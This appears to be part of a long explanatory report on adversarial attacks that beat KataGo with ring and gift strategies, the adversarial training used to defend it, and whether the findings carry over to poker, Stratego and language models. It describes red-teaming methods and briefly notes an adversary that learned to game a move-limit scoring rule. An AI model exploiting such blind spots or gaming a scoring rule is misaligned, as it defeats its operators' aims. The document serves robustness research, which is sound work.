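The adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Suppose KataGo has a single stone inside one of the adversary's groups, and that group is nearly dead. KataGo plays a second stone next to the first, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. If KataGo captured that stone in return, it would again have a single stone in the same place, and the whole board would look exactly as it did before it played the second stone. The superko rule forbids that, so the adversary has time to make a second eye, and the group survives.

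In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary later invaded KataGo's territory several times with stones that correct play would have captured. At move 206 KataGo made its first pointless gift, which did no harm, and it repeated the mistake several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that a gift there would now be disastrous. KataGo made one anyway at move 344, and by move 347 the adversary's group was alive. Another gift, on the left side, reversed the result, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

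KataGo's reason for playing this move is unclear. It trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves they forbid. The gift wouldn't help KataGo even if the recapture were legal.

More search largely fixes the problem. The adversary's results drop sharply beyond 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could carry out the attack only when KataGo played at one visit. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. He and his colleagues suspect that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but searches that area too little to find the danger a few moves later. In a ring attack, the fatal mistake can come many moves before the capture, so even a much deeper search can miss the danger.

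The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Older networks seem to share the flaw, however, since Wu found that they also misjudge positions from the adversary's games. The adversary seems to have learned to steer only one particular network into such positions. When Wu added the positions to KataGo's training, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero in 200 games.

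Partway through training, the adversary also learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training software scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to be ahead at the cutoff instead of winning, so they began counting such games as losses. This cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero.

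### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The defence in KataGo's main run used a tiny share of the games, relied on positions that people had written or collected, and addressed each attack only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training both the victim and the adversary themselves. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its results against the frozen adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new victim.

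In the defensive half of each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about 10% of the training data. That share was based on earlier trials, in which 20% or more often seriously damaged the victim's ordinary play and 5% or less slowed its learning of the defence.

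Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training to resist. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in the pool of training data. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponent was playing bad Go. With very little search, it still often lost.

The adversaries kept using attacks that involved a ring of stones. One put a small living group inside the ring, and the next put a very large group there. In the middle rounds, the adversary marked out its own territory and let the victim invade, so that the invading stones formed the ring. Later adversaries used kos inside the ring, and the last used a compact diamond of stones. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others, but the victims had to learn to beat each one separately.

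The last adversary was used to test the finished defence, so no victim trained against it. It won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though in training it had faced no more than 512. Winning 42% of games by capturing rings of stones shows a serious flaw in the victim, although a win rate below 50% doesn't prove exploitability in the strict sense.

This adversary had trained against every earlier version of the victim, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the finished version, and both again learned to capture rings.

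| Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Started before the original adversary had discovered the ring | 81% | 4% |
| Started from the finished original adversary | 91% | 5% |

The adversary in the top row leaves many of its stones open to capture and gets the victim to build a ring out of bamboo joints. These are pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them, normally a very secure connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim connects it, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, when it could have captured one of the exposed stones instead.

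The adversary in the bottom row passes for its first few moves. When it plays Black, the victim could pass in reply and win at once on komi, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. If the setting is off, the adversary's attack as Black fails. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced some other ring attack.

Both adversaries, like the gift adversary, used 600 visits a move against a victim with 512, but the extra search can't be the main reason they won. With 64 visits a move, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%.

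The two adversaries' collapse at 4,096 visits is the best evidence that the nine rounds of training made a lasting improvement. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked, goes too far in stating that the victim's robustness does not transfer to unseen adversaries. Once the original adversary could beat the 2022 network at low search, it quickly went on to beat it at high search, but neither of these two managed to beat the ninth victim at high search.

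More training might have changed the result. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and nobody can tell from a flat learning curve whether a similar jump is coming. During the nine rounds, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own victims, probably because they had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. This looked like progress for the defence, but the last adversary beat all of those victims, even at high search.

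### What the defences cost

The adversary in the top row of the table took 1,401 GPU-days to train, which Tseng and colleagues give as 5% of the computation used to train the ninth victim. That total includes the original training of the 2022 network. The nine rounds of defence added about 4,400 GPU-days before the last adversary was trained, and the attack took almost a third as much computation as those rounds.

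Most of the compute went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the victims. This is why Tseng and colleagues say that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. That holds only once the attack is known, and a defender who wants to prepare for attacks in advance also needs the compute to find them.

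The ninth victim also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, and was rated 107 Elo points lower across a wider set of games. Its estimated rating of 5,017 is still far above any human's.

It isn't clear that the gain in robustness caused the loss of strength. To simplify their training, Tseng and colleagues used only one set of rules and switched off many of KataGo's usual features, including handicap games, variable komi and quick searches. Any of these changes could have weakened the program. KataGo's main run included a smaller amount of training on ring positions and kept producing stronger networks, though the smaller amount may also do less harm.

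### Whether the defences worked

Adversarial training made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary trained for 750 GPU-days, about 3.5% of the compute used to train its victim, and won about 65% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary that reached 65% against the December 2023 network trained for 4,476 GPU-days, about 13% of its victim's training compute. The compute known to be enough for that win rate therefore rose about sixfold, and nearly fourfold as a share of the victim's training.

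These compute figures are upper bounds, and the next attack showed that the one for the December network was probably higher than necessary. The adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total to train, even though that network had trained on more ring positions. Only 293 of those GPU-days were new, because an attacker who has kept an old adversary needs compute only to update it, much as the defender does with its network.

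The ninth victim apparently hadn't learned to judge rings in general, because a diamond of stones inside the ring gave it more trouble than the shapes it had already met. Rings also differ in size, position, and whether they contain an eye or a ko, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. A program that has to learn the combinations a few at a time will always leave some that an attacker can exploit. Still, some of what the ninth victim learned did generalize, since it largely resisted two new kinds of ring when it searched deeply.

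Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one combination that the defender has missed and has always found one so far. That seems right for the defences they tested. But the nine rounds started from the 2022 network, whose way of playing was already established after nearly 12 billion training steps, and trained the victims for only 256 million more in total. The experiment doesn't show what a network would learn if its training included a wide range of ring attacks from the start.

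Attacks also transferred between the two defences. The last of the nine adversaries won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, without training against it. The two programs had been trained on different examples but shared many of the same weaknesses.

### Routes nobody has tried

The programs reliably learn to beat the attacks they see, so one proposal is to train them on far more. Finding attacks takes a lot of computation, however, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for substitutes that take less. One is latent adversarial training, in which the trainer disturbs the network's internal activations directly and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. This avoids having to find a real sequence of moves that causes the failure. It is unknown whether this would help with rings, since the disturbance would have to produce the same kind of error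 that a real ring produces.

They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that maintain a population of different players. One such method, PSRO, repeatedly trains a new player to do as well as possible against a mixture of the existing ones, which makes it closer to fictitious play than KataGo's training is. A specialist in capturing rings would remain in the population, and later players would have to keep beating it, but PSRO would first have to find that specialist.

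Another program, DeepNash, learned the board game Stratego with a method that aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's tree need not rule out the method. Nobody has reported applying the method to Go at KataGo's level.

The remaining suggestion is to let the victim keep learning instead of staying frozen. A program could record its games and update itself while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This could protect a closed program that people can only play online, because the attacker has to practise against the live version. It would help an open program like KataGo much less, because anyone can download a copy, train against it in private and use the finished attack before the live version has encountered it.

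### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network in these tests was the last and strongest of an older type, and was KataGo's strongest network only briefly. In the same month the project released the first of a larger type, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their modified software couldn't run it without further work.

Updates on the news page of KataGo's training run from May 2024 to April 2026 cover strength, speed, bug fixes and new features, but none reports a test against an adversary. Version 1.16.0, in April 2025, began collecting data for experiments with a new network output and supported boards of up to 50×50. In March and April 2026 the project adopted two stronger networks, trained by an outside contributor with support from a company called ZhiziGo, and began using the larger one for self-play.

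Version 1.16.5 followed in May 2026, and KataGo's release notes describe it as a set of bug fixes with better support for Macs. Version 1.17.0 brought the transformers in July, and 1.18.1 came out on 24 August. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a game-analysis website, says the new networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. A ring attack is a complicated fight, but the announcement doesn't mention rings. Even if the networks make fewer errors in common fights, they could still make a large error in a rare one.

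No published study appears to have trained an adversary against any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. Ju and colleagues published a hybrid network as a defence later that year but tested it only against the original adversary, which both adversarially trained programs had also learned to beat. Wu hasn't claimed that the problem is solved. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview that Go Magic adapted from a podcast, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with, alongside small-board analysis and a famously difficult classical problem.

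## Jagged competence and whether KataGo counts as superhuman

KataGo's retrained networks play ordinary Go better than any human, but they still lose circular groups of stones that a club player would save. AI researchers call such uneven ability jagged, and they disagree about whether a program that has it counts as superhuman.

### Where the word comes from

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) described the abilities of language models as a jagged frontier. They wrote that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about equally difficult. In two experiments, they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

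In one experiment, 385 consultants developed ideas for new products through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those without it. Another 373 consultants worked on a business problem that combined figures with interviews, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A single task can't show where the limits of AI's abilities lie, but the result suggests that using AI without knowing those limits can seriously harm people's work.

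In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in models that solve complex math problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy said he might have seen it before (O'Toole 2026, *Phrase*). *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, discusses failures that no human would make and that have persisted as language models improved.

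Jagged competence is ability that is very high on some tasks and low on others that look similar or easier to people. The definition depends on what people find hard, and there is no reason the same order of difficulty should hold for a program. Lantz, in *go lives*, an interview from August 2026, gives an example from the Go teacher Nate Morse. Morse was studying a game between two copies of KataGo and thought one side had missed a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. The program's own figures showed that it had taken the move into account. Yet KataGo could also ignore a ring that needed one simple defensive move, which most people would find far easier to spot.

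### Weak areas, random errors and hidden gaps

Jaggedness is a pattern of results that different kinds of failure can produce. A known weak area is a type of task that a benchmark shows the system does badly. Random unreliability means that the system makes errors at some overall rate, but no recognizable feature predicts which attempts will fail. A hidden gap is a systematic failure that ordinary use and testing don't reveal, but that anyone who has found it can produce on demand.

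A simple sum shows how they differ. Sort the situations that a system meets into kinds. Let $f_c$ be the share of situations of kind $c$, and $q_c$ the chance that the system fails in one of them. Then

$$\text{overall failure rate}=\sum_c f_c\,q_c$$

In a known weak area, $q_c$ is high and testers measure it separately. With random unreliability, $q_c$ is about the same modest number for every kind. In a hidden gap, $q_c$ is close to 1, but $f_c$ is so small that the product $f_c q_c$ barely affects the total, and nobody has thought to test $c$ on its own. An attacker who knows about the gap can raise $f_c$ from almost zero to almost one without changing $q_c$.

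Wu estimates that large, unsafe rings arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, whereas the cyclic adversary got its ring in nearly every game. At Wu's rate, if KataGo lost every game with such a ring, instead of half of them, to an otherwise equal opponent that judged rings correctly, its win rate would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. Telling a difference that small from chance would take roughly four million games.

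| Failure | Does ordinary play reveal it? | Can an opponent produce it at will? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders, in earlier Go programs | yes | often, before developers added countermeasures | known weak area |
| An ordinary misread | occasionally | no | close to random unreliability |
| The pass attack | no, under human scoring | yes, against little or no search | hidden gap |
| The cyclic weakness in 2022 | almost never | yes, even against deep search | hidden gap |

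The cyclic weakness is the clearest hidden gap of the four. If Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, its faulty method gives the correct count in nearly every game, so testers have almost no chance of detecting the fault from ordinary games.

This placement depends on the date, however, because developers have known since late 2022 that rings in general are a weak area. Particular arrangements can still be hidden gaps, as the ring of bamboo joints was until Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that built one.

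The pass attack also exposed a hidden gap, though a shallow one, since a modest amount of search defeats the attack. Against the network without search, it worked too often to be explained by random error. Human players remove dead stones by agreement, so they never punished KataGo for passing early. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggests that this may be why the flaw lasted for years, since if people could have won that way, they might have found it and had it fixed much sooner.

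The scoring dispute doesn't change this placement, because the network was given the rules in use and its estimate of the final margin was still off by about 220 points on average.

Ordinary misreads are harder to classify. Morse says that KataGo still misjudges whether groups live or die, usually in very complicated positions, and that members of a computer Go forum collect such cases for its training. In commentaries on his own games, Shin Jin-seo has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he considers mistakes. KataGo will usually repeat a misread if it gets the same position and the same amount of search, so these errors aren't strictly random. But they look random to an opponent, who has no general method for reaching the positions where they occur.

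An opponent could try to beat a program by replaying the key moves from a game it had lost. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang wrote that, to his team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first to beat top programs consistently when they used substantial search, without repeating a specific sequence of moves. A collection of misreads can turn out to be a hidden gap once someone works out what the positions have in common.

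### The argument over "superhuman"

That post was originally titled "Go has been un-solved", and readers first objected to that wording. Mathematicians call a game solved when they know its result under perfect play, and nobody knows that for full-size Go. The author had meant only that people considered the problem of building a superhuman Go program settled, and changed the title.

The new title was also contentious. The author argued that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it, because the match score is what counts. One commenter replied that this was misleading, since the humans were using a strategy that another program had found with a great deal of computation. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* made a similar point as a joke, suggesting that people might have a chance against machines if they closely obeyed the machines' orders.

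The commenter compared the attack to preparation in chess. A player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of an opening Carlsen likes and beats him with it gets credit for the win. But if the player could consult a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program on the answers, the commenter thought it doubtful that the player had really beaten Carlsen.

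The author replied that nobody can memorize a whole tree of winning lines, so the computer must supply something general that the player can apply in new positions. If a human coach supplied it, people would call it a strategy. The author accepted that if two silly opening moves gave Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess. The cyclic attack is far from that case, because Pelrine had to play soundly for more than a hundred moves and adapt the plan to each game.

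Morse takes the opposite view and calls KataGo "100% superhuman". He thinks it is within one stone, about 14 points, of a perfect player who doesn't know which mistakes KataGo will make. But that condition excludes the kind of opponent that Wang and colleagues trained.

Some of the people closest to the research now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Adam Gleave says his team has started to use "typically superhuman". Stuart Russell, Gleave's co-author on the 2023 paper, was more critical. He told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", a comment Marcus quotes in *David beats Go-liath*.

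The two camps mostly agree on the facts. Calling a program "superhuman" usually implies both that it plays better than the best humans and that no human can beat it. For most Go programs, these had always seemed to go together until the cyclic attack. KataGo still plays better than the best humans in ordinary games, but humans can beat it with the attack, so Wu's wording is the most accurate available.

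Even a program's average performance depends on its opponents, though. On a server where most players had mastered the cyclic attack, the 2022 network would have had a poor average record.

### Human-robust

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on the word "superhuman". They call a system human-robust if its worst-case performance is better than a human's average performance. More precisely, suppose an all-knowing observer can choose any moment to have a person of ordinary skill make some of the system's decisions. The system is human-robust in a given environment if there is no moment at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the system alone.

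Tseng and colleagues state this in words, but for Go it comes to roughly

$$\max_{e\in E}\ \max_{h}\ \big[\,w_H(h,e)-w_S(h,e)\,\big]\ \le\ \delta$$

Here $e$ is an opponent and $h$ is a moment in a game against that opponent. The system's chance of winning is $w_S$ if it plays on alone and $w_H$ if the person makes some of the decisions. The number $\delta$ is the largest improvement the standard allows. The observer performs the inner maximization by picking the moment when the person can help most. Under this standard, a failure that occurs in one game in a thousand counts as much as one that occurs in every game.

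The phrase "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it refers to someone who has the normal knowledge of a field but is not a genius. Testers can change the skill level by specifying an amateur, a professional or the world champion.

Tseng and colleagues have an observer choose when the person steps in, because the test would be distorted if the person chose the moment, either during the game or afterwards. Someone choosing during the game would have to predict the system's failures or outplay it throughout, which no ordinary player could do against KataGo. Someone looking back after the game would know when to step in, but would also have seen what the wrong move led to. With an observer, the person only has to find the move. They still get a hint, as they would from a printed Go problem, because a player asked to take over will look for danger.

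"Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and testers can set the success rate they require. "Intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may remove stones that an adversary could have used later. These beginners would lose this accidental protection as soon as they learned the stones were dead. In Go, "substantially better" means turning a loss into a win. A stricter version could also count any gain of more than about five points.

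The environment has to be fixed because someone could always invent an opponent that makes the test impossible to pass. For example, a program far stronger than KataGo could be built to resign as soon as it detects a human move. Any person who took over would win at once, so even an excellent system would fail the test. For Go, Tseng and colleagues let $E$ contain the opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and the kind of access their own adversaries had.

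KataGo fails this test by a wide margin. At move 189 of the game that Pelrine annotated, a club player called in by the observer would have had several simple ways to save the ring. The player could also usually answer the later ring attacks by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no good defence, and could answer the gift adversary by keeping the two stones. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would defend correctly virtually 100% of the time, and none of the defended networks meets even this weakest version of the standard. They base the estimate on how easy the saving moves are, which is persuasive, but a trial with a group of amateurs would be better evidence.

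Their other example is image classifiers. Changing each pixel by at most a tiny amount $\epsilon$ can often make a classifier give the wrong answer while people still see the same picture. The classifier makes only one decision per image, so the observer just picks the image. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a classifier with this weakness is probably not human-robust. They say "probably" because researchers are still studying how far such changes also affect human perception. They define $E$ as the set of natural images, but the failures happen on altered copies, so $E$ would have to include those too.

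A system can fail the human-robustness standard and still be much better than the people it is compared with. An amateur who replaced KataGo for a whole game against a professional would almost certainly do worse. A system could also pass and still be exploitable, because a weakness doesn't count under the standard if only another program could find the saving moves. Morse points out that KataGo's weaknesses needn't be easy for people to understand, and that the ring became famous because people could understand it.

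### Whether the contest was fair

The adversary played about a million training games against opponents that did not learn from them. A human champion would notice the trick after one loss and stop falling for it. Morse adds that anyone who searches for a strong player's mistakes will find some, whether that player is Shin or KataGo, and he calls the exercise "kind of rude". He also thinks such attacks are not very interesting because developers can train the program to resist them.

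Shin's match in July 2026 shows how quickly a champion can adjust. He planned to avoid fighting, but KataGo upset the plan with an unusual early move in the first game. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point but made a month of preparation useless. Two days later, Shin started a fight himself and won. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95% in the third game.

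But Shin had also been able to practise against a fixed opponent. He had studied KataGo for months, and Morse says he knew the long opening sequence in the second game from KataGo's own responses. Many other professionals train with the program. Even after all that practice, the world's best player still needed two extra stones, while the cyclic attack let a strong amateur win with none. So unlimited attempts at a fixed opponent don't fully explain the result. The opponent must also have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. The adversary's million games also can't have taught it anything specific to FineArt, which people have beaten with the same strategy.

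The comparison with a champion who learns from one loss counts against KataGo, which had far more than one loss to learn from and still lost to new versions of the ring. KataGo lacks the champion's ability to draw a general lesson from a few examples, which is part of the champion's competence.

The objection still partly holds, because nobody has tested a KataGo that keeps learning while under attack. But people usually play a fixed copy, so the results apply to the program as they use it.

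The experiments also can't show that human champions are free of hidden gaps, since nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of Shin or Carlsen. According to the LessWrong post, such a search would probably find flaws in Carlsen's play, but only ones that another elite grandmaster could exploit. That is plausible, given how long strong players have studied one another's games, but no human champion has faced a search nearly that thorough.

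## Whether the finding carries over from Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. If even KataGo had a serious weakness, they reasoned, many other systems would probably have one too. Tseng and colleagues applied similar reasoning to defences:

1. Go is a favourable setting for building a robust AI system.
2. The natural defences have failed there.
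3. Robustness will therefore probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world applications.

The second step is true of every defence tested against a newly trained attacker. The first is more doubtful. Tseng and colleagues support it with Go programs' large margin over humans, the few moves open to an attacker, the zero-sum nature of the game, and the lack of a fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust play. The defenders also had a clear target, since people understand the ring attack well enough to teach a novice how to stop it.

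### Whether Go is a favourable case

A large margin over humans is an advantage only if more capable systems tend to be more robust. The attack is evidence against that belief, since anyone who held it should have expected KataGo to be robust. Someone who never held it has no reason to see the margin as an advantage, so they learn less about other systems from KataGo's failure. The contrast with language models has also weakened since 2023, when Wang and colleagues described those models as still below human level at many tasks.

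The second reason, that an attacker in Go has few options, holds only in comparison with attackers who can give a language model long inputs. A Go attacker has few options on a single turn, with at most 361 points to play on, but gets more than a hundred turns. With about 250 legal moves on each of 100 turns, there are roughly $10^{240}$ possible sequences. Some successful attacks on language models add only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input, which gives about $10^{47}$ possibilities with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A full page of text allows far more possibilities than either.

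The attacker in Go also has unusual control, because it makes half the moves and can adjust its plan after every reply. A person chatting with a language model has similar control. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page for the model to read has much less, and usually can't change the instruction during the task.

Go programs may have two advantages over language models because Go is zero-sum. In self-play, a program always faces an opponent that is trying to win, whereas most of the text that language models learn from was not written to trick them. This advantage is limited because the opponent is a copy of the program and misjudges the same positions. Go also has a clear aim, so KataGo's loss of a ring of stones can't be blamed on vague instructions. With language models, people often disagree about whether the model should have answered a request.

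The last reason holds in principle, since a perfect Go player would be both as strong and as robust as possible. In practice, the program that went through nine rounds of adversarial training became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. Go is also not the only domain where strength and robustness are compatible. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to resist attacks on simple classification tasks, and the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

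Go is therefore a favourable case for defenders in some ways, mainly because its goal is clear and they knew what to defend against, but it also gives the attacker a lot of control. This makes it less certain than it first appears that the finding carries over to harder settings, though KataGo is still a clear counterexample to the idea that high ability is enough for robustness.

### Whether self-play is to blame

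If self-play caused the blind spot, the Go results might reveal little about systems trained in other ways. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent shared its habits, while language models learn from text by many people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

In Go, the network that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games also misjudged rings, which counts against this explanation. Varied human data doesn't prevent a blind spot if the relevant cases are rare in that data too.

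Self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning*, a 2025 study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, describes a program called Solly that learned by self-play. The researchers froze Solly at successive stages of its training and trained a new opponent against each version. These opponents gained about one point per round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, and their gains shrank as Solly's training went on. The opponents used small networks and a standard learning method, so a better attacker might have found more weaknesses. Still, if self-play always accumulated blind spots, one would expect the gains to grow with training.

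Self-play may work well if it reaches enough different positions. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tests this by starting training games from varied positions instead of always from the beginning. With a fixed computing budget, this helped programs reach low exploitability in games where useful positions are hard to find by chance. This method can also distort what a program learns when players have hidden information, because the starting positions affect what each player should believe about the other's hand. The paper offers a partial remedy. Go has no hidden information, so KataGo's developers could add ring positions without this problem, but they first had to know that rings mattered.

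### Poker and Stratego

Both Go papers suggest that methods from games with hidden information might produce more robust programs. In poker or Stratego, a predictable player gives away what they hold, so good play requires some randomness. Developers of programs for these games have therefore aimed more directly at Nash equilibrium strategies, which no opponent can exploit.

The greatest success is in heads-up limit Texas hold 'em, where bet sizes are fixed. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Researchers could check this because they can compute exploitability exactly in this game.

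No-limit poker, where players can bet any amount, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. The best programs in 2016 solved a simplified version, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, then used the solution in the real game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker to test them. It can query the program's strategy, so after each action it works out the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then chooses its next action on the assumption that neither player will bet again. For a raise of $a$ chips, it estimates a gain of

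$$U(a)=f\,P+(1-f)\big[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the number of chips in the pot, $c$ is the number needed to stay in the hand, $f$ is the chance that the program folds, and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. For example, suppose the pot has 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time. If the attacker wins 40% of the remaining hands, the bet gains 6 chips on average, even though the attacker usually loses when called.

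The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost several big blinds per hand to this simple attacker (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. They included two of the three best programs of 2016, and those three had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Aiming at an equilibrium had produced strong, closely matched programs that were easier to exploit than a player who always folds. Grouping similar hands caused considerably more of the damage than limiting bet sizes.

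The same study shows how much the measured weakness depends on the attacker. With the stack sizes used in the competition, a player who always calls can lose about 50 big blinds per hand to a best response. An attacker that could only fold or call won nothing from this player. An attacker that could also bet won 34 big blinds per hand, or 49 if it waited until the last two rounds to bet.

*DeepStack* (2017), which describes a later poker program, reports that head-to-head results have repeatedly been a poor guide to how close a program is to equilibrium. Even in limit hold 'em, the two show no visible relationship. The poker evidence therefore supports the general lesson from Go that strong average play does not guarantee strong worst-case play, even though the poker and Go programs learned by different methods.

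In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash to approach an equilibrium by changing the rewards of self-play. At each stage, a player's reward for taking action $a$ when the opponent takes action $b$ becomes

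$$r'=r-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\rho(b)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the two players' current strategies, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ are reference strategies, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Each player's reward is now reduced when it favours an action more than its reference strategy does. This keeps the learners from cycling through strategies, so they settle on a stable pair, which becomes the reference for the next stage. The sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in small games, but in Stratego a neural network can only approximate it.

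DeepNash, a Stratego program, won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon server, where it reached third place. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. But their evidence is the theory behind it and its results against people and existing programs, and they say that estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego.

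Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program, has faced a somewhat harder test. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*) matched it against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. They told him it would not adapt to his play, spread the 20 games over three weeks so he could look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for wins and draws. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 games against the program.

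These results show that Ataraxos is very strong and has no weakness that a champion can easily find in 20 games. KataGo would have passed a similar test in 2021. Professionals had used it for years without discovering the ring attack, which took an adversary about a million games to learn and perfect. Ataraxos also learned by self-play, with adjustments that reduce cycles and other instability in training, so its success is as much evidence for self-play as for specialised equilibrium methods.

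The broadest comparison gives little support to the specialised methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play, on counterfactual regret minimisation (the usual approach in poker) or on growing a population of strategies did no better than general-purpose learning methods. The population-based methods include relatives of PSRO, which Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. The general-purpose methods are still improving. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one with more than 15% lower exploitability than its rivals for about 5% more computation. That comparison used mid-sized games, and in the largest games researchers still rely on head-to-head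 play to compare methods.

Equilibrium methods have done best in games small enough to solve and check, and Go is much too large for that. They mainly prevent training from cycling through the same strategies, whereas KataGo's trouble with rings of stones seems to come from positions it almost never saw in training. An equilibrium method that relied on a neural network could make the same kind of error in positions it rarely reached.

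### Larger language models

Language models provide more direct evidence on whether more capable systems are more robust. Howe and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng from the Go research, tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most tasks, the model had to choose between two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An attack added text that didn't change the right answer, and it succeeded if a model that had been correct then gave the wrong answer.

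Larger language models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another with about one-fiftieth as many parameters. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

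Larger Qwen models did consistently better at refusing harmful requests. These versions had gone through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference.

On several tasks, just five rounds of training against attacks reduced their success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. During this training, the attack text came at the end of the input. The larger models stayed fairly robust when it appeared slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. KataGo's retraining had the same limit, because it stopped attacks that used familiar arrangements of the ring but not new ones.

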